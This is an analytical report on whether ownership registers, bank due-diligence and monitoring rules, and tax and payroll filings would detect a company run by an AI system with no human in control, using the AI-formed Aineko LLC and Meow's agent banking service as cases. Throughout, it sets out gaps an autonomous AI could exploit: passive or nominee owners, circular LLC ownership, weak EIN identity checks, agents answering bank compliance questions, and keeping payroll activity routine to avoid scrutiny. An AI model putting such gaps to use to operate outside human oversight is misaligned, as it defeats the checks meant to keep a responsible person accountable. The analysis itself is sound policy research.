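The tax and bank records most likely name a human, probably Conder or someone else connected with ClawBank. An honest application would have had to name one, and Conder's software firm is based in Kent, Ohio. If so, Aineko LLC has a real person behind it who let an AI agent do the paperwork.

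The order of events is uncertain. BlockEden.xyz lists the bank account after the EIN, but JBizNews notes that Manfred had mentioned having a bank account before the Ohio registration. An account opened before the registration could not have been opened in Aineko's name.

It is harder to judge how much Manfred decided for itself. It worked with software that ClawBank had built to form companies, so the option was at least readily available. In July, ClawBank announced that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder told Unchained that this was not a scripted demo, and described the instruction as "one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". The agents apparently chose what to trade and on what terms, but a human had told them to trade. A human may also have told Manfred to form Aineko LLC, in which case Manfred completed the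 forms but did not decide on its own to found a business.

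## Do beneficial ownership registers find the person in control?

Accounts of Aineko LLC conflict over which human, if any, is behind it. Governments set up beneficial ownership registers to identify the human behind each company. The rules still require a human name when an AI system makes the company's decisions, but an investigator may learn very little from that name.

### How the search for an owner works

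FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. The term also covers any natural person with "ultimate effective control" over a company. An AI system therefore can't be a beneficial owner, however many decisions it makes. Open Ownership, which helps governments build these registers, notes in *Predictions and facts* that most national definitions exclude software too.

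FATF sets an order for the search:

1. Look for people with a controlling ownership interest, held directly or through other companies. Countries may set a percentage for this, but no higher than 25%.
2. If nobody controls the company through ownership, or it is doubtful that the owners really do, look for control by other means. Examples include special voting rights, the power to appoint most of the senior management, the terms of a loan, and close personal ties.
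3. If that finds nobody either, name the senior managing official and record that the person holds this position.

The manager named in the third step does not become a beneficial owner. FATF says explicitly that this step does not change the definition and only sets out what to do when no owner can be found. If a register omits that distinction, a reader sees the manager's name and assumes that the search found an owner.

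An AI-run employer would mostly cause problems at the second step, which is already the hardest to carry out. FATF concedes that informal control is difficult to detect and will matter less when a registry routinely collects data.

Suppose that three small warehouse companies all follow the decisions of an AI system, and that each reports its ownership honestly.

| Company | Ownership above the threshold | Control by other means | Likely register entry |
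|---|---|---|---|
| One founder owns everything | The founder | Rarely examined once there is a clear owner | The founder, with 100% |
| Two companies own each other | Nobody, because each chain leads back to the other company | Nobody, unless a person still runs the accounts or signs the contracts | A senior manager, if there is one |
| No owner can be found | Nobody | Nobody | A senior manager, or a statement that there is no beneficial owner |

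The first entry is true. The founder owns the company passively and could sell it at any time. By FATF's examples, the founder arguably controls it too, because the power to replace the AI system is much the same as the power to appoint the management. But the entry does not show whether the founder has ever used that power, and it would be identical if the founder worked in the warehouse every day.

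Circular ownership is easier to resolve when a human controls the companies. In an article for the Tax Justice Network in May 2025, Knobel imagines a man named John who sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. No human is left in the ownership chain, but John still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so the second step of the search should find him. If software does John's work, the second step finds no one. In Britain the company would still have a human director on file, but two American LLCs that manage each other might have no human official to name.

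The third entry is hard to interpret because ordinary businesses produce it too. FATF points out that a company with as few as six shareholders can have none who reach a 20% threshold. Knobel would treat every company claiming to have no beneficial owner as high risk and investigate all its shareholders. That might expose some AI-run companies, but investigators would spend most of their time on ordinary businesses with several partners.

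### How accurate are the entries?

Most evidence on accuracy is about missing or implausible data. According to FATF's guidance, only 9% of the countries that FATF and its regional partners had evaluated were effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest result on any FATF measure of effectiveness. Fewer than half had rules that met most of FATF's standard. In many countries, nobody collected the owner's name, or nobody checked it properly.

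*Beneficial Ownership Verification* (Knobel, 2021) lists problems found in unverified ownership data. More than 300,000 companies claimed to have no beneficial owner, and more than 400 were part of circular or near-circular ownership structures. Some people were listed as the owners of over 100 companies each, which Knobel took as a sign of nominees. Companies had also written "British" in 500 different ways. These variations are probably innocent, but they make it harder to match one person's records across companies. None of these figures measures how often a company lists a plausible person who isn't its real owner, which is the error that matters most here.

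FATF wants countries to verify who the people named as beneficial owners are and whether they really are the beneficial owners. Britain's new identity checks verify only who they are, and a registry rarely has information about how a company makes its decisions.

Companies also have little reason to report their beneficial owners accurately. Knobel argued in September 2026 that traditional company registers worked even though officials accepted nearly anything, because a company benefits from correctly declaring who can sign on its behalf. People likewise tell the land registry the truth because the entry protects their house. But nobody needs an entry in a beneficial ownership register to vote, collect dividends or run a company, so companies comply if they want to or fear a penalty. Knobel, who has campaigned for these registers for years, concedes that most of them do not work effectively,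 even in Britain, where anyone can search the data for free. An AI-run employer would have no more reason to comply than other companies, and perhaps less if no human expected to pay the penalty.

### The American register and its rollback

The United States had no national ownership register until the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act required FinCEN to collect the names of the people who own or control companies for a law enforcement database. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the act exempted 23 categories of organization, largely because other regulators already supervised them. The act still covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

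Reporting began in January 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, federal judges in Texas later suspended the requirement nationwide, and it came back into force on February 18, 2025. Twelve days later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule exempted them that March, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. No court had required the exemption. In December 2025 a federal appeals court had held that the act was within Congress's powers and did not on its face violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August 2026.

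Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report to FinCEN. Bisanz and colleagues put their number at about 20,000. These companies have 30 days from registration to file, and they name only owners who are not US persons, so a company owned entirely by US persons files a report that names no owners. Aineko LLC, formed in Ohio in May 2026, has never had to tell FinCEN who owns it. An AI-run employer formed in any US state would also be exempt, although its bank would still have to ask about its owners.

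The Treasury's main reason for ending domestic reporting was the burden on small businesses. Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the rule relieved millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings* puts the saving at $9 billion a year. Opponents of the act had cited a larger FinCEN estimate, quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, of more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion over the first two years. Spread over 32.6 million businesses, that is about five hours and $900 each. The Treasury kept the requirement for foreign companies because it regards foreign criminals as the greater danger.

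Critics reply that foreign criminals can use American companies. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement from a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, says they commonly do, and that the rule also fails to address criminals at home. It quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who said the exemption had "significantly hindered" prosecutors investigating shell companies. GAO, which has no stake in the dispute, concluded in May that the Treasury should address the gaps the exemptions had left. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) had raised the country's international rating on company ownership from "non compliant" to "largely compliant", and the FACT Coalition warned that the rollback put this rating at risk.

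The critics are right about the distinction between foreign and domestic companies. A foreigner's company now reports nothing if it was formed in Delaware, but must report if it was formed abroad and registers in Delaware. The complaint about cost is also fair, since millions of harmless businesses had to file so that investigators could trace a few bad ones.

The database would have done little to reveal that software was running a company, because it held whatever name the company declared. But an investigator who had already found one AI-run employer could have searched it for other companies that named the same person, and might have found a whole group of AI-run employers.

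That use is disappearing because FinCEN plans to delete the old records on domestic companies and US persons in a single sweep of the database. On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the deletion and overturn the rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that the Treasury has exempted 99.9% of the businesses covered by the act and will finish deleting their data by February 2027.

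The Treasury can exempt further classes of company if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing (Federal Register, 2025). In their suit, the states say that the Treasury failed to consult these two officials properly, and that an exemption this wide rewrites the law. They also have a strong point about the deletion. *Shall Be Maintained*, by the blogger davidlopezkurtz, quotes a clause of the act that requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company ends. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says that a victory for the states could bring back domestic reporting, but that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the information.

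### Who can look at European registers

The European Union has kept its ownership registers but closed them to most of the public. A 2015 directive gave outsiders access if they could show a legitimate interest, and a 2018 directive dropped that condition. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the guarantee of public access after a privacy challenge (Pearson, 2022, *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency*). Outsiders again had to show a legitimate interest. Knobel says the EU had opened the registers because this condition did not work, and he cites a 2025 Transparency International finding that it was failing again in most member states.

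The court has since ruled twice more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-684/24 and C-685/24* (2026) held that ownership rules can cover Italian trust mandates, in which a firm manages property for someone else. According to eucrim's *ECJ*, the judges also found access based on a legitimate interest compatible with the right to privacy. By then, the dispute had kept Italy's register from operating, according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticized Italy for blocking access even for law enforcement.

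The other ruling, in September, extended the reasoning from beneficial owners to shareholders. Latvia had put the names, identity document numbers and holdings of all shareholders in public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held that EU law forbids unconditional access to such data, because it can reveal a person's wealth and nobody can control how others use it once it is public. The judgment suggested limiting access to people with a legitimate interest.

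Knobel objects on practical grounds that an investigator can't confirm who ultimately owns a company without knowing who owns every company in between, which shareholder lists show. An outsider would detect a company with no humans the same way, by following the chain of owners and finding that it never reaches a person. Beneficial ownership registers are rarely a substitute, since only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions that the Tax Justice Network monitors make theirs public, as Knobel noted in ACAMS Today. The court's answer is that police and banks can still consult the registers. This is reasonable as long as they do, but the Italian case shows that they sometimes cannot.

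A new EU regulation applies from July 2027 and will give member states a common definition of beneficial ownership, with a general threshold of 25%. A directive passed with it changes the rules on access to the registers. Under Italy's draft law to implement the directive, as described by the Italian law firm LCA (2026), authorities would search the register directly, banks and other regulated firms would use it to check their customers, and other people would need a legitimate interest.

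### Counting whoever benefits

Knobel has also proposed changing the definition of a beneficial owner. His 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network distinguishes four ways in which AI might be involved in a company:

1. A human registers and controls the company, and uses AI to create a fake identity.
2. A human controls the company, and AI automates the registration, possibly for many companies at once.
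3. A person or another company registers the business but lets only AI control it.
4. AI both registers the company and controls it.

A human is in control in the first two cases, and Knobel thinks they raise roughly the same problems as nominees and ready-made shelf companies. The third case is the passive owner. The fourth has no human at all, and Open Ownership knew of no precedent for it. Aineko LLC is not clearly a precedent, because there are doubts about who signed its papers.

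In the third case, Knobel separates simple automation from AI that acts autonomously. If a founder programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, the founder still controls it, much like someone who sets up a trust and leaves instructions. But he argues that if even the developers cannot predict or control what the system does, a founder with no technical background cannot reasonably count as the person in control.

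Whether the founder can switch the AI system off or replace it seems a better test of control than whether the founder can predict what it will do. Owners cannot predict what their human managers will do either, but the power to dismiss those managers still counts as control. A founder who keeps the power to stop or replace the system remains a beneficial owner in a meaningful sense, but one who has given it up may not.

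Knobel would address both of the harder cases by counting people who benefit from a company as well as those who own or control it. The Tax Justice Network's *Glossary* (2022) proposes adding to FATF's definition any natural person who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from the company. Colombia already counts people with the right to receive dividends. To apply the test, a registry would need information about a company's assets, bank accounts and payments, which is far more than a copy of a passport. Knobel hopes the test would also leave at least one human liable for any harm the company caused. Under FATF's guidance, by contrast, a person's enjoyment of a company's assets is only a reason to investigate whether that person could be in control.

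The test would work well against a human who uses an AI-run company to make money, the case Knobel mainly has in mind. He expects people to keep wanting the profits. The test would also cover a passive owner who is entitled to dividends but never takes them, because its wording includes anyone who "may" benefit.

It works much less well for a company that pays only wages, rent and suppliers. An AI system might set up a warehouse business like this, employ ten people on equal wages, and use whatever money is left to hire more staff. If the business's only shareholder is another company that the AI system also runs, no human has a right to dividends.

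Read literally, the proposed definition would make all ten workers beneficial owners, since a wage is a benefit. They control nothing, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the company's conduct. A 25% threshold would exclude these ten, who each receive 10% of the wages, but in a company with three equally paid workers, each would receive a third and count as an owner. Excluding ordinary pay for work, along with what landlords and suppliers earn, would avoid counting workers as owners, but the company would then have no beneficial owner under this test either.

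A registry could treat a business as suspicious if no human is entitled to the money it makes, because few businesses are like that. It could also look for a worker or consultant who is paid far above the normal rate. But many charities have no owners and spend most of their income on staff, so they would look suspicious too. To tell a charity from an AI-run employer, someone would have to find out whether the people on its board actually make its decisions.

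## What does a bank ask before and after it opens an account?

A bank is better placed than a registry to notice that no human is running a company, because it checks the people behind the company at the start and then sees its transactions for years. US law gives banks duties at both stages. The identity check is a real obstacle to an AI system acting alone, but the later monitoring is much less likely to expose an AI-run employer that pays its workers on time.

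### Identifying the company and the people behind it

The older of the two main US rules, the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, treats the company itself as the customer. It requires a bank to obtain the company's name, physical address and taxpayer number before opening an account. A company still waiting for its taxpayer number (EIN) can open an account if the bank confirms that it has applied for one. The bank must then verify the company's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

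A bank may be able to verify a company from its certified articles of incorporation or business license alone. Chase looks for an active registration on the state's website and asks LLCs more than a year old for another document, such as a certificate of good standing. A properly registered AI-run employer could supply all of this. Under this rule, the bank has to look at the individuals with authority over an account only in riskier cases where it cannot verify the company any other way.

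The 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule filled that gap with its two tests. The ownership test covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and the control test covers one person with significant responsibility for running it. The control test matters more for an AI-run employer, because changing the ownership structure does not avoid it. A nonprofit corporation generally has no owners to report, but must still name someone in control. If a law firm is the trustee of a trust that owns a company, FinCEN accepts that there may be no human to name as owner, but the bank must still identify a person under the control test. Two LLCs that own each other would also have to name a person in control.

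The rule exempts a few kinds of account, such as those that finance equipment leases. The exemptions do not cover an account that can pay third parties, so a payroll account would not qualify.

FinCEN lets a bank collect the details of a company's owners and controller from whoever opens the account. The bank can verify an absent owner's identity from a photocopy of a driver's license, which the rules do not allow when the same person opens a personal account. This helps companies that cannot easily bring everyone to a branch, such as one with four owners in different cities. But a bank's records could list someone as the controller of a company when nobody at the bank has ever spoken to them. Banks can ask for more, contact the owner or compare the details with other records.

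When a bank cannot establish who a customer is, its written procedures must cover when to refuse, restrict or close the account and when to report a suspicion.

### What changed in 2026

The US government revised or proposed to revise these rules several times in 2026. None of the changes removes the requirement to name a human and verify that person's identity.

| Month | Change | Status | Likely effect on an AI-run employer |
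|---|---|---|---|
| February | Banks can check a company's beneficial owners only at its first account, on doubt, or according to risk | In force, but optional for banks | Fewer repeat checks on a company already accepted |
| April | Banks would give more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones | Proposed; would apply 12 months after a final rule | Less scrutiny if the business looks ordinary |
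| June | Regulators issued an advisory on people without work authorization and their employers | Issued | More attention to some payrolls, for a different reason |
| August | US companies became permanently exempt from reporting their owners to FinCEN | In force, but challenged in court | No government record for the bank to compare |
| November | Banks could no longer accept a certain kind of tax number for beneficial owners, and could ask about immigration status | Proposed; comments due January 19, 2027 | Fewer people could be named |

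The February order applies separately at each bank and to each company, so an AI system that set up a second company would need a verified human for that one too. FinCEN stressed that banks must still monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions.

The April proposal could matter more in the long run. It would rewrite the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs. Customer due diligence is sometimes called the "fifth pillar" of these programs, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). Banks would keep their due diligence duties but direct more resources toward higher-risk customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. That makes sense for catching drug traffickers, but a small warehouse with ten employees and steady bills would probably count as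 low risk, even if an AI managed it. The proposal would also encourage better detection by giving banks credit for effective use of AI and other advanced monitoring tools, according to language quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

The June advisory, listed in NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, gives banks a reason to look at how some businesses pay their staff. An AI-run employer whose workers were all authorized to work would not be its target.

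The November proposal would make the February relief permanent and add two changes that follow from an executive order on immigration and finance. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks could no longer accept the individual taxpayer identification numbers that the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Banks could also ask about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors justified it. Both changes concern who the named person is, so neither would help a bank find out whether that person runs the business.

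In June, regulators also proposed extending customer identification rules to issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a stable value.

### Why banks still ask who owns a company

Banks must still ask about a company's beneficial owners because that duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The August exemption changed only what companies report to the government under the Corporate Transparency Act.

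The exemption made the banks' duty harder to do well. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped the government database would help with their due diligence. A bank could have compared the owners a company named to it with those the company had named to FinCEN. This would have exposed some careless lies, but not a company that named the same nominee to both.

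Bank records are a poor substitute for a central database. Each bank keeps its ownership forms until five years after the account closes and does not file them with FinCEN, so the information is spread across thousands of institutions. Investigators can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to banks, which must search for matching accounts and transactions. But FinCEN says that banks need not report the beneficial ownership information attached to a match. An investigator who has identified one nominee might not learn from such a request which other companies have named the same person.

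British and EU rules require banks to understand more about a company than US rules do. Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require banks to take reasonable measures to understand a corporate customer's ownership and control structure, while US banks need not investigate it independently. British banks also cannot rely solely on the Companies House register, and must report material discrepancies between the register and what they find. The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 sets similar duties and requires banks to update customer information at least every five years, or every year for high-risk customers.

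A European bank would therefore be more likely to ask who controls two companies that own each other. It would have much less to ask about a company wholly owned by one person whose passport raises no concerns.

### Opening an account remotely

US banks can open accounts for customers who never visit a branch, if their procedures address the extra risk. Many business customers now apply through a financial technology firm, which runs the website or app while a partner bank holds the money. The firm typically collects the documents and does the first checks, and the bank decides which customers to accept.

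The bank remains legally responsible. It can formally rely on another institution's checks only if that institution has anti-money-laundering duties, answers to a federal financial regulator and certifies its work every year, according to the eCFR. A technology firm outside federal financial regulation does not qualify, but the bank can still hire it to collect and screen information. US bank regulators confirmed in 2023 joint guidance that using an outside firm does not reduce the bank's responsibility.

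False identities appear to be a common problem for financial institutions. In an analysis published in January 2024, FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the reports they filed in 2021, or 42%, to the misuse of identity. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. They include failed attempts and many kinds of consumer fraud, so they do not measure how often a company gets an account by naming an invented owner.

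According to FinCEN's November 2024 alert on AI-generated media, banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, particularly of fake or altered identity documents, and some of the people behind them had opened accounts. Institutions often discovered the fakes when they reviewed the account-opening documents again, so some forgeries had passed the first check. An AI-run employer that relied on an invented person would risk being discovered this way for as long as it kept the account, while one with a real, willing owner would not face that risk.

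### Which human does Meow's service need?

Meow's service for forming companies and opening accounts shows how little of this process still requires a person. Press coverage of an earlier version suggested that no person was needed. The Miami Herald wrote that banks had always wanted a human to sign, and that this lock "just came off". Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* encouraged that reading by listing KYC checks among the tasks an agent can complete.

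A more detailed post from June contradicts this. Arvanaghi (2026), in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, writes that identity verification requires a human "by design, not by limitation". The human is the company's beneficial owner. The process works as follows:

1. The AI agent signs up with a business email address and retrieves the passcode from the inbox, to which the founder has given it access.
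2. It submits the company's details and documents, then sends the beneficial owner a link to Plaid's identity check.
3. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driver's license and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes.
4. Once the owner passes, Meow gives the agent a digital key to the account.

By default, this key lets the agent view the account and prepare payments, but the owner must approve each one. An owner who accepts the risks can instead choose full autonomy, which lets the agent pay people without asking. A human therefore only has to pass a five-minute identity check and switch off approvals. They could then become a passive owner who never looks at the account again.

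This is still far from an AI system getting an account for itself, because the bank has the name of a real person, who can cancel the agent's key at any time. The bank behind the account that ClawBank reported for its agent Manfred should also have verified someone.

Meow also requires the LLC's operating agreement, because it sets out who can act for the company. An LLC that followed Bayern's design would have an agreement under which software makes the company's decisions. The bank would see this in the application and have reason to doubt the name on the control form. A passive owner's company would more likely have a standard agreement that names the owner as manager.

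Another Meow post, *How a Cayman Entity Opens a US Business Account* (2026), describes what happens after the agent applies. A Cayman Islands company got an account in just over 24 hours, while most US banks had once needed four to six weeks. Meow first ran automated checks, including a search for sanctioned people and politicians among the owners. The partner bank's compliance team then approved the application overnight. The founder had signed a tax form and reviewed the application, and another owner had uploaded an identity document at the agent's request.

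This is a vendor's account of an anonymized customer, and the speed may not be typical. More importantly, Meow says the agent can answer the compliance team's follow-up questions from the company's documents, without going back to the founder every time. Those questions are one of the bank's few chances to hear from the person who is supposed to be in control. If an agent answers them, the bank may learn that the paperwork is consistent but not whether the founder understands the business.

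The agent in this example also checked the owners' names against the company's Cayman ownership register. There is no longer a federal equivalent of this register for US companies.

However, Meow's records could show more about who makes decisions than an ordinary bank's. The launch post, Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026), says that agents' actions go into the same audit log as human ones and that each agent can have its own key. A compliance officer with access to that log could look for accounts where software had started every payment for months and no human had approved any. An ordinary bank might see only a series of logins with the owner's password.

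### Watching the account

After opening an account, the bank compares what the customer does with what it expected. FinCEN tells banks to use information from account opening to build a baseline of expected activity, such as the usual number of monthly deposits or the use of wire transfers. Software normally flags unusual transactions, and an analyst decides whether there is an innocent explanation.

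A bank may have to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report after it opens an account. This duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more when the bank suspects that the money comes from crime, that someone is evading reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and is unusual for the customer. The bank usually has 30 days from detecting the activity to file the report, and it must not tell the customer about it. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification* makes clear that identity checks do not replace this work.

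None of these grounds mentions a business managed by software. If a bank learned that the person named as controller had no real role, it would have to question its ownership information and perhaps ask again. But US rules set no schedule for reviewing customers, so the bank might not find out. Even when a bank reviews an account, it need not update the ownership information unless something has raised a concern.

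Suppose a founder runs a warehouse for a year and then gradually leaves its decisions to an AI system. The founder still owns the warehouse, the address stays the same and the suppliers get paid. The bank could not tell from the account that the founder was no longer in control.

A bank can seriously harm an employer by closing its account. A business that pays wages every two weeks might have only days to find another bank before its workers went unpaid, and the new bank would check its beneficial owners again. An AI-run employer that depended on one cooperative human would then need that person's help at short notice, so it would have good reason to keep its account activity routine.

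### How monitoring failed at TD Bank

TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to crimes including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties to the Justice Department and regulators. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022, while its managers tried to keep costs flat.

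Some of what it missed was obvious. One money laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash in accounts held by nominees, and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing the transactions. A jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell company accounts before the bank reported it.

The unmonitored transactions included domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, or ACH, the network that normally carries direct-deposit wages in the United States. An AI-run employer that banked with TD in those years could have paid its staff without the bank's monitoring system checking any of the transfers. TD is an extreme case, and other banks have presumably noticed the penalty, but it shows that a large bank can have a formal monitoring program and still overlook most of its customers' activity for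 years.

### What an ordinary payroll looks like

A bank that monitored everything would still have trouble finding anything wrong with a normal payroll. Suppose the ten warehouse workers each earn $20 an hour, work 40 hours a week and are paid every two weeks. Their wages come to $16,000 before deductions, and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes adds $1,224. If the employer uses a payroll company, as many small firms do, that company takes the money from the employer's account and pays the workers and tax agencies. The bank would see one or two withdrawals of almost the same amount every other Friday, made by a payroll company it already knows.

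If the owner had told the bank to expect a warehouse with ten employees, those withdrawals would match the activity the bank expected. Monitoring systems flag signs of crime, such as money that arrives and leaves within hours, and wages paid on time show almost the opposite pattern. An AI-run business might even look more regular than a family firm whose owner sometimes pays household bills from the company account.

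The money coming in is more likely to attract attention. A bank should ask questions if a warehouse has no customers or investors and relies on transfers from an unexplained source. But a new company with a genuine investor also pays wages for months before it earns much. A business that had planned for ten workers and suddenly paid a hundred could also raise an alert.

A group of AI-run companies might leave more traces. FinCEN's guidance on reporting large cash transactions tells banks to presume that businesses with a common owner are separate unless there are signs otherwise, such as shared staff and premises or one company repeatedly paying another's expenses. The guidance applies when cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in a day, so companies that paid everyone electronically would not trigger it. An analyst investigating something else might still notice the same pattern.

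Even when an alert prompts the bank to ask questions, they will mostly be about where the money came from and what it paid for. An AI system running a real warehouse could answer with genuine invoices and contracts. The bank might discover that the owner is passive if it phoned to ask why the company had hired three more people, but a normal-looking payroll gives it little reason to call.

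## What do tax and employment registrations add?

A company's payroll may look ordinary to its bank, which sees much less detail than the tax and labor agencies. The company has to report to those agencies worker by worker. But only a few of these reports must identify who runs the business, and the agencies do most of their checking after the first wages are paid.

### The tax number

Of these steps, the application for an EIN is the most likely to stop an AI system that has no human to name. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) describe the responsible party as someone who can control the company "as a practical matter". When the IRS requires a signature for an LLC, an authorized member or officer who knows its affairs must sign. A founder who still runs the business when applying can truthfully meet these conditions, and may have no change to report after becoming a passive owner.

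Most applicants get an EIN without dealing with an IRS employee. *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, found that the IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in fiscal year 2024, 87% of them online. The online system validates the details as the applicant types them, then issues the number immediately. The IRS rated this system at the lowest of three federal levels of identity assurance, which requires no link between the applicant and a specific real person. TIGTA recommended the next level, which requires evidence that the claimed identity exists. The IRS agreed to move up only if its own yearly evaluations supported the change.

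The audit also found that applicants had used nine Social Security numbers to obtain 10,271 EINs between 2018 and 2023, an average of more than 1,100 per number. The IRS limits each responsible party to one EIN a day, but someone who applied four days a week for six years could exceed that average without breaking the limit. Other applicants did break it, and obtained 8,206 EINs on days when the same responsible party received more than one. The IRS blocked the nine numbers in September 2024, after TIGTA pointed them out. One real person could therefore be the responsible party for many companies before the IRS noticed.

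The IRS told the auditors that it would raise the limit to ten a day in October 2025, because legitimate businesses sometimes need several companies quickly. In IRS staff guidance from July 2026, the limit is still one a day.

The rule that a company cannot be the responsible party has also failed at times. TIGTA found more than 126,000 EINs issued between June 2019 and December 2023 that listed another business in that role. The IRS traced a sample of them to its own employees, who had entered or updated the records by hand under conflicting instructions. These EINs were well under 1% of those issued in that period, so an AI system without a human could not count on such a mistake.

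### From registration to the first hire

Once it has an EIN, the employer opens a state account for unemployment insurance and, in states that tax wages, another for withheld income tax. States commonly ask for the name of an owner or officer, often with a Social Security number, but normally nobody has to appear in person.

State agencies can take months to rule on a new employer. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Additional Planning Guidance for the Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets a target of deciding 90% of new employers' unemployment tax status within 90 days of the end of the quarter in which they first owe the tax. If the warehouse paid its first wages in early January, a decision in late June would still meet the target, though the company would have paid its staff about a dozen times by then.

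Nearly every state also requires workers' compensation insurance. The insurer needs to know what the workers do and how much they earn, because both affect the premium, and it normally audits the payroll after the policy year ends. An auditor who visited the warehouse might notice that nobody there could explain who made the decisions. But the auditor would be checking whether the company paid the right premium, and could do most of that from good payroll records.

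Checking a worker's right to work does require a human. Within three business days of the worker's start, someone acting for the employer must examine the worker's documents, in person or, for some employers, over live video, and sign Form I-9 under penalty of perjury. The employer can appoint almost anyone to do this, including another employee. The signer vouches for the worker's documents, not for who owns the employer. The employer keeps the form in its files unless an inspector asks for it.

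The employer must also report each new hire to the state, usually within 20 days. Labor departments often compare these reports with unemployment claims to help find people who collect benefits while working, according to BenefitsPRO's *Employers paying the price as unemployment insurance fraud escalates* (2021).

### Counting the filings for ten employees

Suppose the warehouse company hires ten people in January, keeps them all year, and operates in a state with an income tax. This is a typical count of what it would file for that year, leaving out tax payments and counting each worker's form separately:

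| Filing | Number | Does the company name a human who runs it? | What agencies can compare it with later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIN application | 1 | Yes, the responsible party | Tax returns and other EIN applications |
| State withholding and unemployment registrations | 2 | Usually an owner or officer | EIN records and known fictitious employers |
| New-hire reports | 10 | No, only the worker | Unemployment claims |
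| Quarterly federal payroll tax returns | 4 | No, but someone signs | Tax payments and annual wage statements |
| Quarterly state withholding returns | 4 | No, but someone usually signs | State tax payments |
| Quarterly state unemployment wage reports | 4 | No, but someone usually signs | Benefit claims |
| Annual federal unemployment tax return | 1 | No, but someone signs | State unemployment tax payments |
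| Annual state withholding summary | 1 | No, but someone usually signs | Quarterly returns and wage statements |
| Annual wage statements (Form W-2) | 10 | No, only the worker | Workers' own tax returns |
| **Total** | **37** | **At most 3** | |

The company names a human in charge on at most three of the 37 filings, all at the start. Signature requirements are a weaker check than they seem, because an authorized payroll company can sign a client's federal payroll returns. But payroll companies often verify a client's representative before moving money, so they may be a bigger obstacle than some of the agencies.

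The number of filings grows by two for each additional worker hired that year. A company that hired 100 people would make 217 filings, and one that hired 1,000, about the workforce in Cotra's lower guess, would make 2,017. Both would have to name the person in charge only as often as the company with ten workers. If the AI system instead spread 1,000 workers over 100 companies of ten, it would make 3,700 filings and name a responsible human up to 300 times. Each company would look smaller, but investigators would have many more chances to find the same name twice.

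The filing itself would hardly slow an AI system down, because payroll software already produces most of these forms. An employer could also avoid filing many of them by using another firm's payroll registrations.

### Personal liability for payroll tax

An employer withholds income tax and the worker's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes from each paycheck, and holds this money in trust for the government. If the money never arrives, the IRS can recover the full amount from any responsible person who willfully failed to pay it over. This is an important exception to the rule that an LLC's members are not liable for its debts.

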